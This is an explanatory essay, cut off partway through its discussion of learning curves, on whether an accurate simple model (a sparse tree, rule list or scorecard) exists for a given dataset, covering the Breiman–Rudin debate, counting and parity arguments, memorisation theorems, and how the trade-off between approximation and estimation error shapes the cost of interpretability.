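# Does a simple machine-learning model always exist for a given dataset?

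## What does it mean for a simple model to exist for a dataset?

Machine learning fits prediction rules to a dataset of recorded examples. In the simplest case, the dataset is a table in which each row is one case, such as a loan applicant. One column holds the label, which is the outcome to predict, such as whether the applicant repaid the loan. The other columns hold features, which are recorded facts about the applicant, such as age or income. A model is any rule that predicts a case's label from its features. Models range from rules short enough to write on an index card to ones with millions of numbers that no one could follow by hand.

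Some researchers in interpretable machine learning, which builds models people can read, believe that for many prediction problems there exists a model small enough to fit on a card that predicts as well as the best complex one, even where nobody has found it yet. If they are right, a bank or a court that relies on an unreadable model often gets no extra accuracy from it. Whether anyone can find the simple model and whether people would understand it are separate questions.

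To compare two models, an analyst needs a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. For yes-or-no labels, the most common loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. A model's training loss is its average loss on the rows it was fitted to. Its true risk is its expected loss on new cases from the same source. Computing the true risk exactly would take an endless supply of new cases, so analysts estimate it by holding back some rows as a test set, or by cross-validation, which repeats this with a different slice of the data each time and averages the results. The gap between training loss and true risk can be large because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it memorises chance patterns in its training rows and so predicts those rows perfectly but new cases badly.

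A learning method chooses from a limited set of models, its hypothesis class. All decision trees with at most 10 leaves form one such class. The models that recur in this debate are easiest to see on the loan example:

- A sparse decision tree sends each case through a few yes-or-no tests to a leaf that holds the prediction: past default? If not, income above 30,000?
- A rule list is a chain of if-then statements: if there is a past default, predict default; else if the applicant is under 21 and has no job, predict default; else predict repayment.
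- A scoring system adds up small whole numbers: two points for a past default, one for a short credit history, and a prediction of default from two points upwards.
- An additive model scores each feature separately, often with a curve, and adds up the scores: risk falls with age until 30 and then levels off, and a second curve does the same job for income.
- Boosted trees are hundreds of small trees fitted in sequence, each to the errors that the earlier ones left, with the prediction coming from their sum.
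- A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with thousands of weights or many more.

A sparse model has few parts, such as leaves, rules or non-zero coefficients. In most versions of the claim, the simple models are sparse models of the first four kinds, and they have to perform as well as boosted trees and neural networks.

### From Breiman's dilemma to Rudin's reply

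The dispute goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. He co-wrote CART, a 1984 program for growing decision trees, and invented the random forest, a large collection of trees that vote on each case. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two things he had seen in years of applied work.

Many different models of the same data often have almost the same error. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five of 30 features for a linear equation, and generally many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman once refitted a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He worried that if dozens of equations fit equally well, an analyst has no good reason to believe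 what any one of them suggests about how the world works.

He called the other observation the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. In his experience, accurate prediction generally required complex methods. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. As evidence, he cited a comparison on ten datasets, in which the forest made fewer errors than a single tree on every one. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to extract information from the accurate model.

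In a reply printed by the journal, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac reported the opposite experience. He had built an additive scorecard with 162 weights, and on test data it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had developed on the same dataset. He had also tried hard to improve the scorecard by adding interactions between features, but nothing helped. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception.

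Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that it was no exception. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. It also criticized a diagram from a 2016 call for proposals by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which drew the trade-off as a smooth curve. The curve was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Rudin cited contrary experience from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance, while interpreting the models and then repairing the data brought large gains.

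Rudin based the argument that accurate simple models exist on Breiman's Rashomon effect, and declined to argue that nature is simple underneath. A finite dataset cannot determine a single best model, so a large and varied set of models may all be reasonably accurate. The larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model, or to have a member close enough to a simple model that the simple one is nearly as accurate. Rudin pointed out that quite different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which suggests that such sets are often large. The argument is only about what is likely, since a large set of accurate models could in principle contain no simple one. Turning it into theorems requires further assumptions about how the simple models are spread among the complex ones.

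Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argued that the two observations in Breiman's 2001 article generally cannot both hold, because the conflict between simplicity and accuracy should mostly vanish where there are many good models. Rudin attributed the conflict Breiman saw to too narrow an idea of a simple model, which seems to have covered linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, the score must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then flattens out, which an additive model can represent. Breiman gave "trees" a B, but he had graded only CART, which grows and prunes a tree by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree overall.

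One failed search is indeed weak evidence that no simple model exists. But that does not show that better small trees existed for Breiman's ten datasets. One of the ten consisted of images of handwritten digits, and Rudin excludes image problems from the argument because their labels contain little of the randomness that is supposed to produce many good models.

### The claim as a formula

Call the set of models that count as simple F1, and the larger set that provides the standard F2. F1 lies inside F2, as single trees lie inside the set of all sums of trees. Write L(f) for the true risk of a model f, and θ for the tolerance, the amount by which the simple model may be worse and still count as equally good. The claim is that some f in F1 satisfies

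L(f) ≤ min { L(g) : g in F2 } + θ.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr use essentially this set-up in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They define the Rashomon set of a class as all the models in it whose loss is within the tolerance of the best model's loss. In those terms, the claim is that the Rashomon set of F2 contains at least one member of F1.

Every simple model also belongs to the complex class F2, so the best simple model can match the best model in F2 but can't beat it. Hoadley's scorecard beat a neural network, but those were two fitted models, each found by one search on limited data. The formula compares the best models in the two classes, whether or not anyone has found them.

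The formula is true or false only once its terms are specified, and some choices make it trivial. Suppose "simple" means "a decision tree" and the loss is training loss. The claim is then true of every consistent dataset, meaning one in which no two rows have the same features but different labels, because a tree with one leaf for each distinct row reproduces every label. But that tree may need 10,000 leaves for 10,000 distinct rows, so the definition of "simple" must also limit size. Rudin suggested in 2018 that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and in 2025 that a simple model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Another way to control size is to add a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a tree gains a leaf only if that leaf reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

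Nobody knows the risk of the best model in a large, complex class, so researchers use a stand-in. In 2018 Rudin suggested the accuracy of boosted trees; Semenova and colleagues used the lowest error among five standard algorithms. A simple model that matches the stand-in may still perform worse than some complex model that no one has fitted, so these tests are slightly biased towards finding that a simple model exists.

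Tolerance and loss have to be chosen together, and Breiman's ten datasets show how much these choices affect whether a simple model exists. The last two columns below are calculated from his error rates by subtraction and division.

| Dataset | Forest error (%) | Single-tree error (%) | Gap (points) | Tree error ÷ forest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.03 |
| Ionosphere | 5.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 | 2.04 |
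| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Glass | 22.0 | 30.4 | 8.4 | 1.38 |
| Soybean | 5.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 1.51 |
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 3.65 |
| Satellite | 8.6 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 1.72 |
| Shuttle | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 8.86 |
| DNA | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 1.59 |
| Digit | 6.2 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 2.76 |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, the value that Semenova and colleagues used in their experiments, the single tree matches the forest on five of the ten. With a tolerance of one point it matches only on the shuttle data. Suppose the tolerance is relative instead, so that the tree's error may be at most 10% higher than the forest's. Then the shuttle data drop out, because the tree makes about nine mistakes there for the forest's one, and diabetes is the only dataset left. (These are CART trees of whatever size its pruning left, so the figures record what one program found and not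 what F1 contains.)

If the tolerance is 50 percentage points, every dataset with two possible labels has a simple model. A model that ignores the features and always predicts the more common label is wrong at most half the time, so its accuracy is within 50 points of even a perfect model's.

In more recent comparisons too, whether a simple model is as good as a complex one can depend on the tolerance chosen. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, of 0.917 for a complex model and 0.900 for an additive one. The additive model is therefore as good at a tolerance of 0.02 but not at 0.01. The paper treats the gap as a real loss in performance. The loss measure can also be something other than an error rate. Hoadley noted that in fraud control, a client may care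 about the dollars saved when staff can look at only 0.5% of transactions, and that the model with the fewest misclassifications is not the one that maximises those savings.

Whether a simple model exists also depends on the features. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that a model is linear only relative to a fixed set of inputs. The same is true of whether a model is small. In Hoadley's simplified account of how his company scored credit-card customers, the raw inputs were twelve monthly bills and twelve monthly payments. Engineers turned them into features such as the number of times in six months that a customer was more than two months behind. A single threshold on that feature is equivalent to a complicated function of the raw inputs. But if any feature is allowed, the claim that a simple model always exists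 becomes trivial again, because a tree with two leaves can match a neural network when one of the columns contains the network's yes-or-no prediction.

Finally, the loss may refer to old data or new. The formula uses true risk, but researchers often work with training loss, which they can compute, and a claim about one may not hold for the other. Even true risk assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Lin and colleagues study what happens when they do not, for instance when a model is used in another hospital. Suppose the true pattern in the first hospital is a linear part plus a curved remainder g, and in the second it is the same linear part plus a·g, with the same mix of patients in both. In the second hospital, a flexible model that learned g has an extra squared error proportional to (1 − a)², while a linear model that left g out has one proportional to a². The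 linear model therefore has the smaller error whenever a is below one half, that is, when less than half of the curved pattern carries over. If the pattern is stable, the flexible model does better, and if the linear part changes, leaving out g gives no protection. This again compares two models chosen on old data. F2 still contains whatever model is best in the second hospital, but the analyst had no way to pick it.

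### Every dataset, most datasets, this dataset

With all of that fixed, the claim still has three readings, and they call for different evidence.

A single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that every dataset has a simple, accurate model. Rudin does not defend so broad a claim. In the 2018 article, she denies that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is *necessary* and says that the belief in one is "often not true", particularly for structured data with meaningful features. She concedes that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision.

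Researchers still disagree about whether most datasets in practice have an accurate simple model. Breiman wrote that accuracy "generally" requires complex methods and that Hoadley's result was an exception. Rudin replied in 2025 that it is the norm, at least for most tables of data with noise in the outcomes. Settling this requires counting how many datasets in a collection have an accurate simple model, and the result will depend on how the datasets were chosen. Rudin complained in 2018 that journals tend to reject papers that find little or no difference between algorithms, which encourages authors to leave out datasets where their new method does not do well and to tune the older methods carelessly. That would make complex models look better than they are. Including many small, noisy tables would bias the count toward simple models.

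*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of a trade-off as contentious. According to its summary, sceptics consider the trade-off sound in theory but seldom observed in practice. They therefore defend the claim that a simple model exists for most datasets, but give up the claim that one exists for every dataset.

A lender or a hospital wants to know whether a simple model exists for its own dataset. It can show that one does by finding the model and testing it on fresh cases. Showing that none exists is harder, because it requires ruling out every model in F1, and a poor result from CART does not do that. The frequency of simple models across other datasets is useful only for judging beforehand whether the search is worthwhile.

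### Small, interpretable, understood

F1 limits a model's size, which a computer can count, but interpretability is harder to define. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. One is simulatability, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which requires each input, weight and step to have its own meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, still called the concept ill-defined and sorted its candidates by Lipton's categories.

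Small models can fail these tests. A linear equation with five weights is easy to compute, but if its inputs are anonymous codes or elaborate engineered quantities, nobody can say what the weights mean. The weights can mislead even when the inputs are plain. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A model of a readable type can also be too big to follow. According to Lipton, a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin also counts a short formula as a black box if a company keeps it secret.

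A large model can also be easy to interpret. Rudin describes a loan model made of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, each a short combination of conditions. A rejected applicant needs to see only the one that applied. Rudin therefore holds that interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition, only definitions that suit a domain.

It takes experiments to find out whether people understand a model that is both small and readable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the display showed a model with two features or eight, and whether its coefficients were visible.

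People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. They were no more inclined to follow them, though doing so would have improved their estimates. On apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where the model's price was far too high, participants who could see the coefficients corrected it less than those who could not. The likely cause is information overload. The difference essentially disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note flagging the unusual apartments. In another experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, those with visible coefficients caught its mistakes more often than before. The participants were laypeople recruited online, so loan officers or doctors who use the same model every day might do better.

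## Can the claim be true of every dataset?

The claim cannot be true of every dataset, because there are far more ways to label a table than there are small models.

### More labelings than small trees

A table with 20 yes-or-no features can have 2^20, or 1,048,576, different rows. If each row occurs once and can be labeled yes or no whatever labels the others have, there are 2^(2^20) possible labelings, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

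A decision tree with 32 leaves has 31 splits, which can be arranged in about 2^54 ways. Each split tests one of 20 features, which gives 20^31 choices, or about 2^134. Each leaf predicts yes or no, which gives another 2^32. Multiplying these gives about 2^220 trees. Smaller trees don't need to be counted separately, because adding useless splits turns them into 32-leaf trees with the same predictions. Each tree reproduces exactly one labeling, so at most 2^220 of the 2^1,048,576 labelings have a 32-leaf tree that gets every row right.

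The claim is still false if some error is allowed. At 10% error, a tree is accurate enough for every labeling that differs from its predictions on at most 104,857 rows. There are at most 2^(h × 2^20) such labelings, where h = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469, or about 2^491,778. Together, the 32-leaf trees are therefore accurate enough for at most 2^491,998 labelings, fewer than one in 2^556,000. Even at 49% error, barely better than tossing a coin, they are accurate enough for at most one labeling in 2^82. Each extra leaf multiplies the number of trees by only about 2^7.3, so most labelings need some 76,000 leaves or more to reach 10% error.

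The same argument applies to other kinds of model. If a model must be written in 1,000 characters, at 8 bits a character, there are at most 2^8,000 models of any kind, which is negligible compared with the number of possible labelings of a million rows. The argument also works for smaller datasets. With 1,000 distinct rows and up to 10% training error, 32-leaf trees can fit fewer than one in 2^300 of the possible labelings.

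However, these labelings refute the claim only if the complex class F2 is rich enough to fit them. If F2 includes trees with a leaf for every row, its best member makes no mistakes. If F2 is instead a class of networks of limited size, it fails on most labelings just as small trees do. Every model in both classes is then wrong about half the time, so the claim holds trivially. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. When labels are random and there are enough rows, no model of bounded size achieves an appreciably lower loss than guessing.

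Even where F2 contains a perfect model, nobody could find it from part of the table. David Wolpert proved in 1996, in his no-free-lunch theorem, that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen rows right when averaged over all labelings. A bank would therefore lose no achievable accuracy by using a simple model on such data. A stronger counterexample would be a labeling that a compact complex model can represent and some method can learn.

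### Odd or even

One such labeling is parity, where the label is yes when the number of ones among k chosen features is odd. For k = 10, a neural network with ten hidden units can compute it. A learner who knows that the label is the parity of some of the 20 features can identify those features from a few dozen random rows by solving equations in odd-even arithmetic.

A small tree predicts the parity of the k features hardly better than guessing. Suppose that all combinations of feature values are equally likely. If the path to a leaf skips even one of the k features, that feature is as likely to be one as zero, so the total is as likely to be odd as even, and the leaf is right exactly half the time. (*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) relies on the same fact, that any incomplete subset of the bits carries no information about their parity.) A leaf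 can do better only if its path tests all k features, and then at most one case in 2^k reaches it.

Let p be the share of cases that end in leaves of this better kind. With L leaves in the tree, p is at most L/2^k. The tree can be right on all of those cases and is right on half of the rest, so

accuracy ≤ p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2 ≤ 1/2 + L/2^(k+1).

For k = 10 and L = 32, the bound is 1/2 + 32/2,048, or about 51.6%. Reaching 90% accuracy takes at least 820 leaves for k = 10 and about 839,000 for k = 20. Other simple models do somewhat better, but still poorly. For k = 10, a scoring system that gives one point for each input equal to 1 and predicts "odd" at five or more points is right on 638 of the 1,024 combinations, or 62.3%.

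*Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) uses parity in a general method for constructing hard cases. It starts from a function that no low-degree polynomial predicts better than chance and replaces each input with the parity of ℓ new bits. Every decision tree below a certain size gets the new function wrong almost half the time, and that size grows exponentially with ℓ.

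The bound depends on the inputs being uniform. If no row ever has more than one of the ten features switched on, a chain of ten splits with eleven leaves predicts the parity perfectly. So the same rule can have a small tree in one population but not in another.

### The answer depends on the columns

Adding a column to the table that records whether the number of ones is odd lets a tree with a single split classify every case correctly. Only the list of features has changed, not the cases or their labels.

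*Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) studies parity decision trees, in which each split may test the parity of any set of inputs. The universal claim fails for these trees too. Twenty features have about 2^20 parities, so if every parity becomes a column, each of the 31 splits in a 32-leaf tree has about a million options. The number of such trees rises from 2^220 to about 2^706, which is still far fewer than the 2^1,048,576 possible labelings. Extra columns chosen in advance can therefore make some labelings easy, but most stay hard. To make a given labeling easy, someone has to pick a column that suits it.

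Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, work out how the existence of a simple tree depends on the tests it may use. They fix a yes-or-no concept and a set of tests, and ask how deep a tree must be to approximate the concept under any distribution of inputs. Their example is a disc in the plane, with each point labelled by whether it lies inside.

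If the tests may look only at the horizontal coordinate, no tree of any size works for every distribution, because it cannot tell apart two points that lie one above the other. If the tests may use any straight line, a tree can reach any accuracy under any distribution. But the depth has no ceiling: as the points crowd towards the edge of the disc, the tree has to approximate the circle with more and more sides. If there is an empty ring around the disc, a polygon fits inside the gap, and one fixed depth is enough for every distribution. (A column for the distance from the centre would again reduce the tree to one split.)

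Bressan and colleagues prove that these three cases are the only ones, provided the menu of tests has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is). Surprisingly, nothing lies between the second case and the third. Suppose trees of some fixed depth d beat a coin toss by a fixed margin under every distribution. Then, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, for any finite set of points, some weighted vote among such trees is right on every point. A limited number r of the trees is enough for the vote. Attaching copies of each tree to the leaves of the one before turns the vote into a single tree of depth at most r × d. This bound holds for every distribution and however small the permitted error.

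But a fixed depth can still be large. With 20 yes-or-no features, every labeling falls into the favourable third case because a tree of depth 20 can reproduce it, yet most labelings need tens of thousands of leaves. So the theorem shows why the choice of tests matters, but a lender can't use it to determine whether its own model would fit on a page. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how to find the tree.

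### Data that a model has to memorise

Adding a well-chosen column can let a simple model fit parity because the labels follow a short rule. In some datasets the labels follow no short rule, so an accurate model has to store many individual cases.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a sample contains many that appear exactly once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will hardly ever recur. Others represent a group that makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the sample size, and predicting such a group correctly improves accuracy on new data. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise the labels of both to get the useful ones right. In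 Feldman's definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts the label when the example is in the training data but probably would not if the example were left out.

By Feldman's theorem, a learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples that its model gets wrong, where τ₁ is roughly the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. For n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples adds about seven percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%. If their roughly 8,500 labels are unrelated to one another, writing them down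 takes about 28,000 bits, while a 32-leaf tree takes a few hundred.

The theorem assumes that the learner isn't given the frequencies beforehand, and that it can't predict a subpopulation's label well without seeing an example from it. Feldman gives two reasons why the second assumption might hold. One is that the labels follow no simple pattern, so no small model exists. The other is that a small model exists because the labels follow a simple pattern, but finding that pattern would take too much computation.

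For some problems, a model has to retain much more than labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a task meant as an abstraction of language modelling, where real models have memorised people's phone numbers. Each of N subpopulations has its own random string of d bits. A training example names the subpopulation and gives the start of its string, cut off at a random point and possibly corrupted by noise. The label is the next bit. When the sample size equals N, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The model has to keep nearly all the bits in those examples, because a new case may test any position in the string. With 10,000 strings of 1,000 bits and no noise, the paper's bound implies that a model close to the best achievable accuracy takes up about 1.8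 million bits.

The result holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model, but the proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, so that one string gives no clue to another. They also need many subpopulations with only one example each. If the sample grows to a large enough multiple of N log N, these subpopulations disappear and the lower bound weakens. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorisation necessary in high-dimensional yes-or-no problems where the learner has just one relevant example.

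Brown and colleagues also describe a variant in which a small model exists but the learner still needs a large one. It uses a single string of, say, 1,024 bits, and new cases concern only two fixed positions in it. Anyone who knew the two positions could write the whole model in 22 bits. A learner with a single example doesn't know them, and has to keep about 500 bits on average to do nearly as well as possible. So a large lower bound on what a learner must output doesn't always mean that no small model exists. In the original task, no small model can be accurate across the whole of every string, because the strings are random and the counting argument applies to them.

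Logistic regression can memorise training data too. In a second task, identifying the cluster that a string of bits came from, Brown and colleagues trained a multiclass logistic regression on synthetic data. An attacker could query the trained model and reconstruct the once-seen training examples with essentially no errors. Logistic regression is a weighted sum, a form people usually consider readable, but it has a weight for every feature in every class, which gives it plenty of room to store a training set.

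### Real labels are not random

Defenders of simple models can reply that real datasets don't look like this. Random labelings are typical only if every labeling is equally likely, and the labels in a hospital or a bank come from structured processes. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far the theorems about memorisation apply to more typical datasets.

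Goldblum and colleagues used compression to test the point about structure. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. Almost no strings can be compressed by much. The chance that a program at least 100 bits shorter than a random string can output it is at most 1 in 2^99. No general method can find the shortest program, but any working compression gives an upper limit on its length.

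They used trained neural networks as the compressors. If a network gives the correct label a probability of p, recording that label takes about −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted correctly with high confidence takes almost no space. They then added the size of the compressed network and of the decoding program. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. This rules out random labels with extremely high confidence. They conclude that no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build models for real data.

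Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give less direct evidence, based on which labelings networks favour. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 rows and 2^128 labelings. The number of labelings with complexity K grows as 2^K. But when they set a network's weights at random, the probability of getting any particular labeling fell roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels that growth.

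They then trained networks on 64 of the rows and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 labelings that fit the training rows perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks did well when the true labeling was simple and poorly when it was very complex. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the networks' preference for simplicity and made them significantly worse on the simple labelings. Networks with this preference succeed on many real problems, so the labelings in those problems are probably simple in the same sense.

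The claim requires a different sense of simplicity from that one. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of outputs, and Goldblum and colleagues measured it by the length of a program. Every small tree can be written as a short program, since 220 bits specify a 32-leaf tree on 20 features and a fixed piece of code can run it. But many short programs can't be written as small trees. One line of code computes the parity of 20 features, while a tree needs about 839,000 leaves to get it right 90% of the time. The program keeps a running total as it goes through the features. A tree can store one only in its branches, so it has to repeat the same count separately in each.

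Labels can be compressible and still need a description much too long for an index card. Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits. A description in 100,000 bits would prove that the labels have structure, but it would fill about a dozen cards of 1,000 characters each.

Compressibility therefore answers the counting argument, but it does not show that real datasets have small trees. Whether a dataset has one depends partly on how much of the program's computation someone already did when preparing the columns. Hoadley's count of how often a credit-card customer fell behind is a running total of this kind.

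## When does restricting a learner to simple models cost accuracy?

On a parity table, the best small tree is far less accurate than the best complex model, so a learner restricted to small trees will be less accurate too. On many real tables the gap is smaller, and accuracy also depends on how close the learner gets to the best model in its class. It has to pick a model using a limited number of rows, and the more models it can choose from, the easier it is to pick a bad one that happens to fit those rows.

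In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study what happens when a learner must choose from F1, the acceptable models in a larger set F2. They do not define interpretability. They assume only that someone has sorted the models in F2 into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The sorting may depend on the task and the audience but not on the training rows. Otherwise, an analyst could fit a huge network and then declare it readable, even though the learner had searched all of F2. The learner in their analysis returns the model with the lowest training loss.

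### Two sources of error

Write L₁* for the lowest true risk of any model in F1, and L₂* for the lowest in F2. Let f₁ be the model that the learner picks from F1 after seeing n rows. Its true risk splits into two parts:

L(f₁) = L₁* + [L(f₁) − L₁*].

L₁* is the approximation error, which adding rows does not reduce. The bracketed term is the estimation error, the extra risk from choosing a model using limited data. We write e₁(n) for this estimation error and e₂(n) for the same quantity in F2.

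Restricting the learner to F1 can never lower the approximation error, because F1 is a subset of F2 and so L₂* ≤ L₁*. A simple model exists, in the sense of the earlier formula with tolerance θ, exactly when L₁* − L₂* ≤ θ. This condition doesn't involve estimation error.

To bound the estimation error, let G be the largest gap between training loss and true risk for any model in a class. The chosen model's true risk is at most its training loss plus G, and its training loss is no higher than that of the best model in the class. The best model's training loss is at most its true risk plus G, so the estimation error is at most 2G. Removing models from a class can't increase G, so this bound is never higher for F1 than for F2.

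For a class with N models, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each model in turn) gives a limit on G for error rates. With 95% probability,

G ≤ √( ln(40N) / 2n ).

For the 32-leaf trees on 20 yes-or-no features, where N is about 2^220, the ceiling of 2G is 79 percentage points at 500 rows and 2.5 points at 500,000. For the class of all 2^1,048,576 labelings, the ceiling is 170 points even at 500,000 rows, which guarantees nothing. Classes with infinitely many models need a different measure of capacity, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For a class with VC dimension d, G shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n).

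These are worst-case upper bounds, and actual estimation errors are often much smaller. A smaller bound therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Restricting the learner to F1 usually reduces estimation error, but it may not, especially if F1 is nearly as rich as F2.

### Lose, draw or win

Subtracting one learner's risk from the other's gives the price of simplicity:

L(f₁) − L(f₂) = (L₁* − L₂*) − (e₂(n) − e₁(n)).

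When the number of rows is much larger than the capacity of F2, both estimation errors, e₁ and e₂, are close to zero and only the approximation gap remains. The restriction then lowers accuracy only if the best simple model is clearly worse than the best complex one. With fewer rows, e₂ can be much larger than e₁. This difference may cancel the approximation gap or exceed it, in which case the simple learner predicts better. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that papers reporting a trade-off therefore don't contradict papers reporting a gain from interpretability.

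Whether restricting a learner to simple models reduces accuracy depends on the number of rows, the capacity of each model class, and how well the best simple model fits. Capacity can depend on the data, because a class with very many models may behave like a small one if most of them make the same predictions on the cases that occur.

An invented loan table shows the reversal. Ten yes-or-no features divide the applicants into 1,024 equally common groups. In each group, 80% of applicants share the same outcome, and nothing in the table predicts which applicants make up the other 20%. In nine groups out of ten, the usual outcome matches past behaviour, so applicants with a past default usually default again and the others usually repay. In the remaining tenth, scattered at random, the usual outcome is the opposite.

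Let F1 be the trees with at most one split, which amount to 22 different rules. The best one looks only at past default and is wrong for 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% of applicants. Let F2 be all the ways of assigning a prediction to each of the 1,024 groups separately. Its best member is wrong for 20%. The F2 learner goes by the majority of training rows in each group, and tosses a coin where there is a tie or no row at all. The expected errors are:

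| Training rows | Simple model, total error (%) | Complex model, approximation error (%) | Complex model, estimation error (%) | Complex model, total error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 43.0 |
| 5,000 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 25.3 |
| 500,000 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

At 500 rows, 61% of the groups have no training row and another 30% have just one, and that row shows the unusual outcome one time in five. The simple learner uses the 500 rows to choose among 22 rules and almost always picks the right one. The two learners are equally accurate at about 4,500 rows. A more careful F2 learner could fall back on the past-default rule instead of guessing at random. That would cut its error at 500 rows to 27.7%, still slightly higher than the simple tree's.

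### When the larger class learns faster

Small samples don't always favour small classes. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an exception, when the best model in F2 makes almost no mistakes but the best model in F1 makes a fair number.

Telling a model with 20% error from one with 21% requires precise estimates of both error rates, and the uncertainty in those estimates shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. But if a class contains a perfect model, a single mistake is enough to rule out any other model. A model with 5% error has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of making no mistakes on 200 rows. So if F2 contains a perfect model and F1 does not, the estimation error of F2 can fall in proportion to C₂/n, where C₂ is its capacity, while that of F1 falls only as √(C₁/n). With C₂ = 100, C₁ = 10 and n = 10,000, these are 0.010 and 0.032, ignoring constants. F2 then has the smaller estimation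 error as well as the smaller approximation error, even though its capacity is ten times larger.

Parity is an extreme case. Let F1 be the 32-leaf trees, let F2 be those trees plus every parity of the 20 features, and let the label be the parity of ten of the features. If all combinations of features are equally likely, a tree in F1 matches the label on at most 51.6% of cases, and a wrong parity matches it on exactly half. The chance that any of these models fits 250 random rows without a mistake is below one in 400,000, so a learner using F2 will almost certainly find the exact rule from that many rows. A learner restricted to F1 will still be wrong more than 48% of the time, however many rows it gets. Ruling out every model that makes a mistake wouldn't work on the loan table, where no model can get below 20% error.

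### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a method's performance on new cases against the number of rows it trained on. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) drew these curves for 36 datasets, with between about 1,000 and two million rows. They compared logistic regression, the method with less capacity, with trees built by the program C4.5, which grow larger as the data grow, including versions that average many trees. They split each dataset randomly ten times and gave both methods the same training and test rows.

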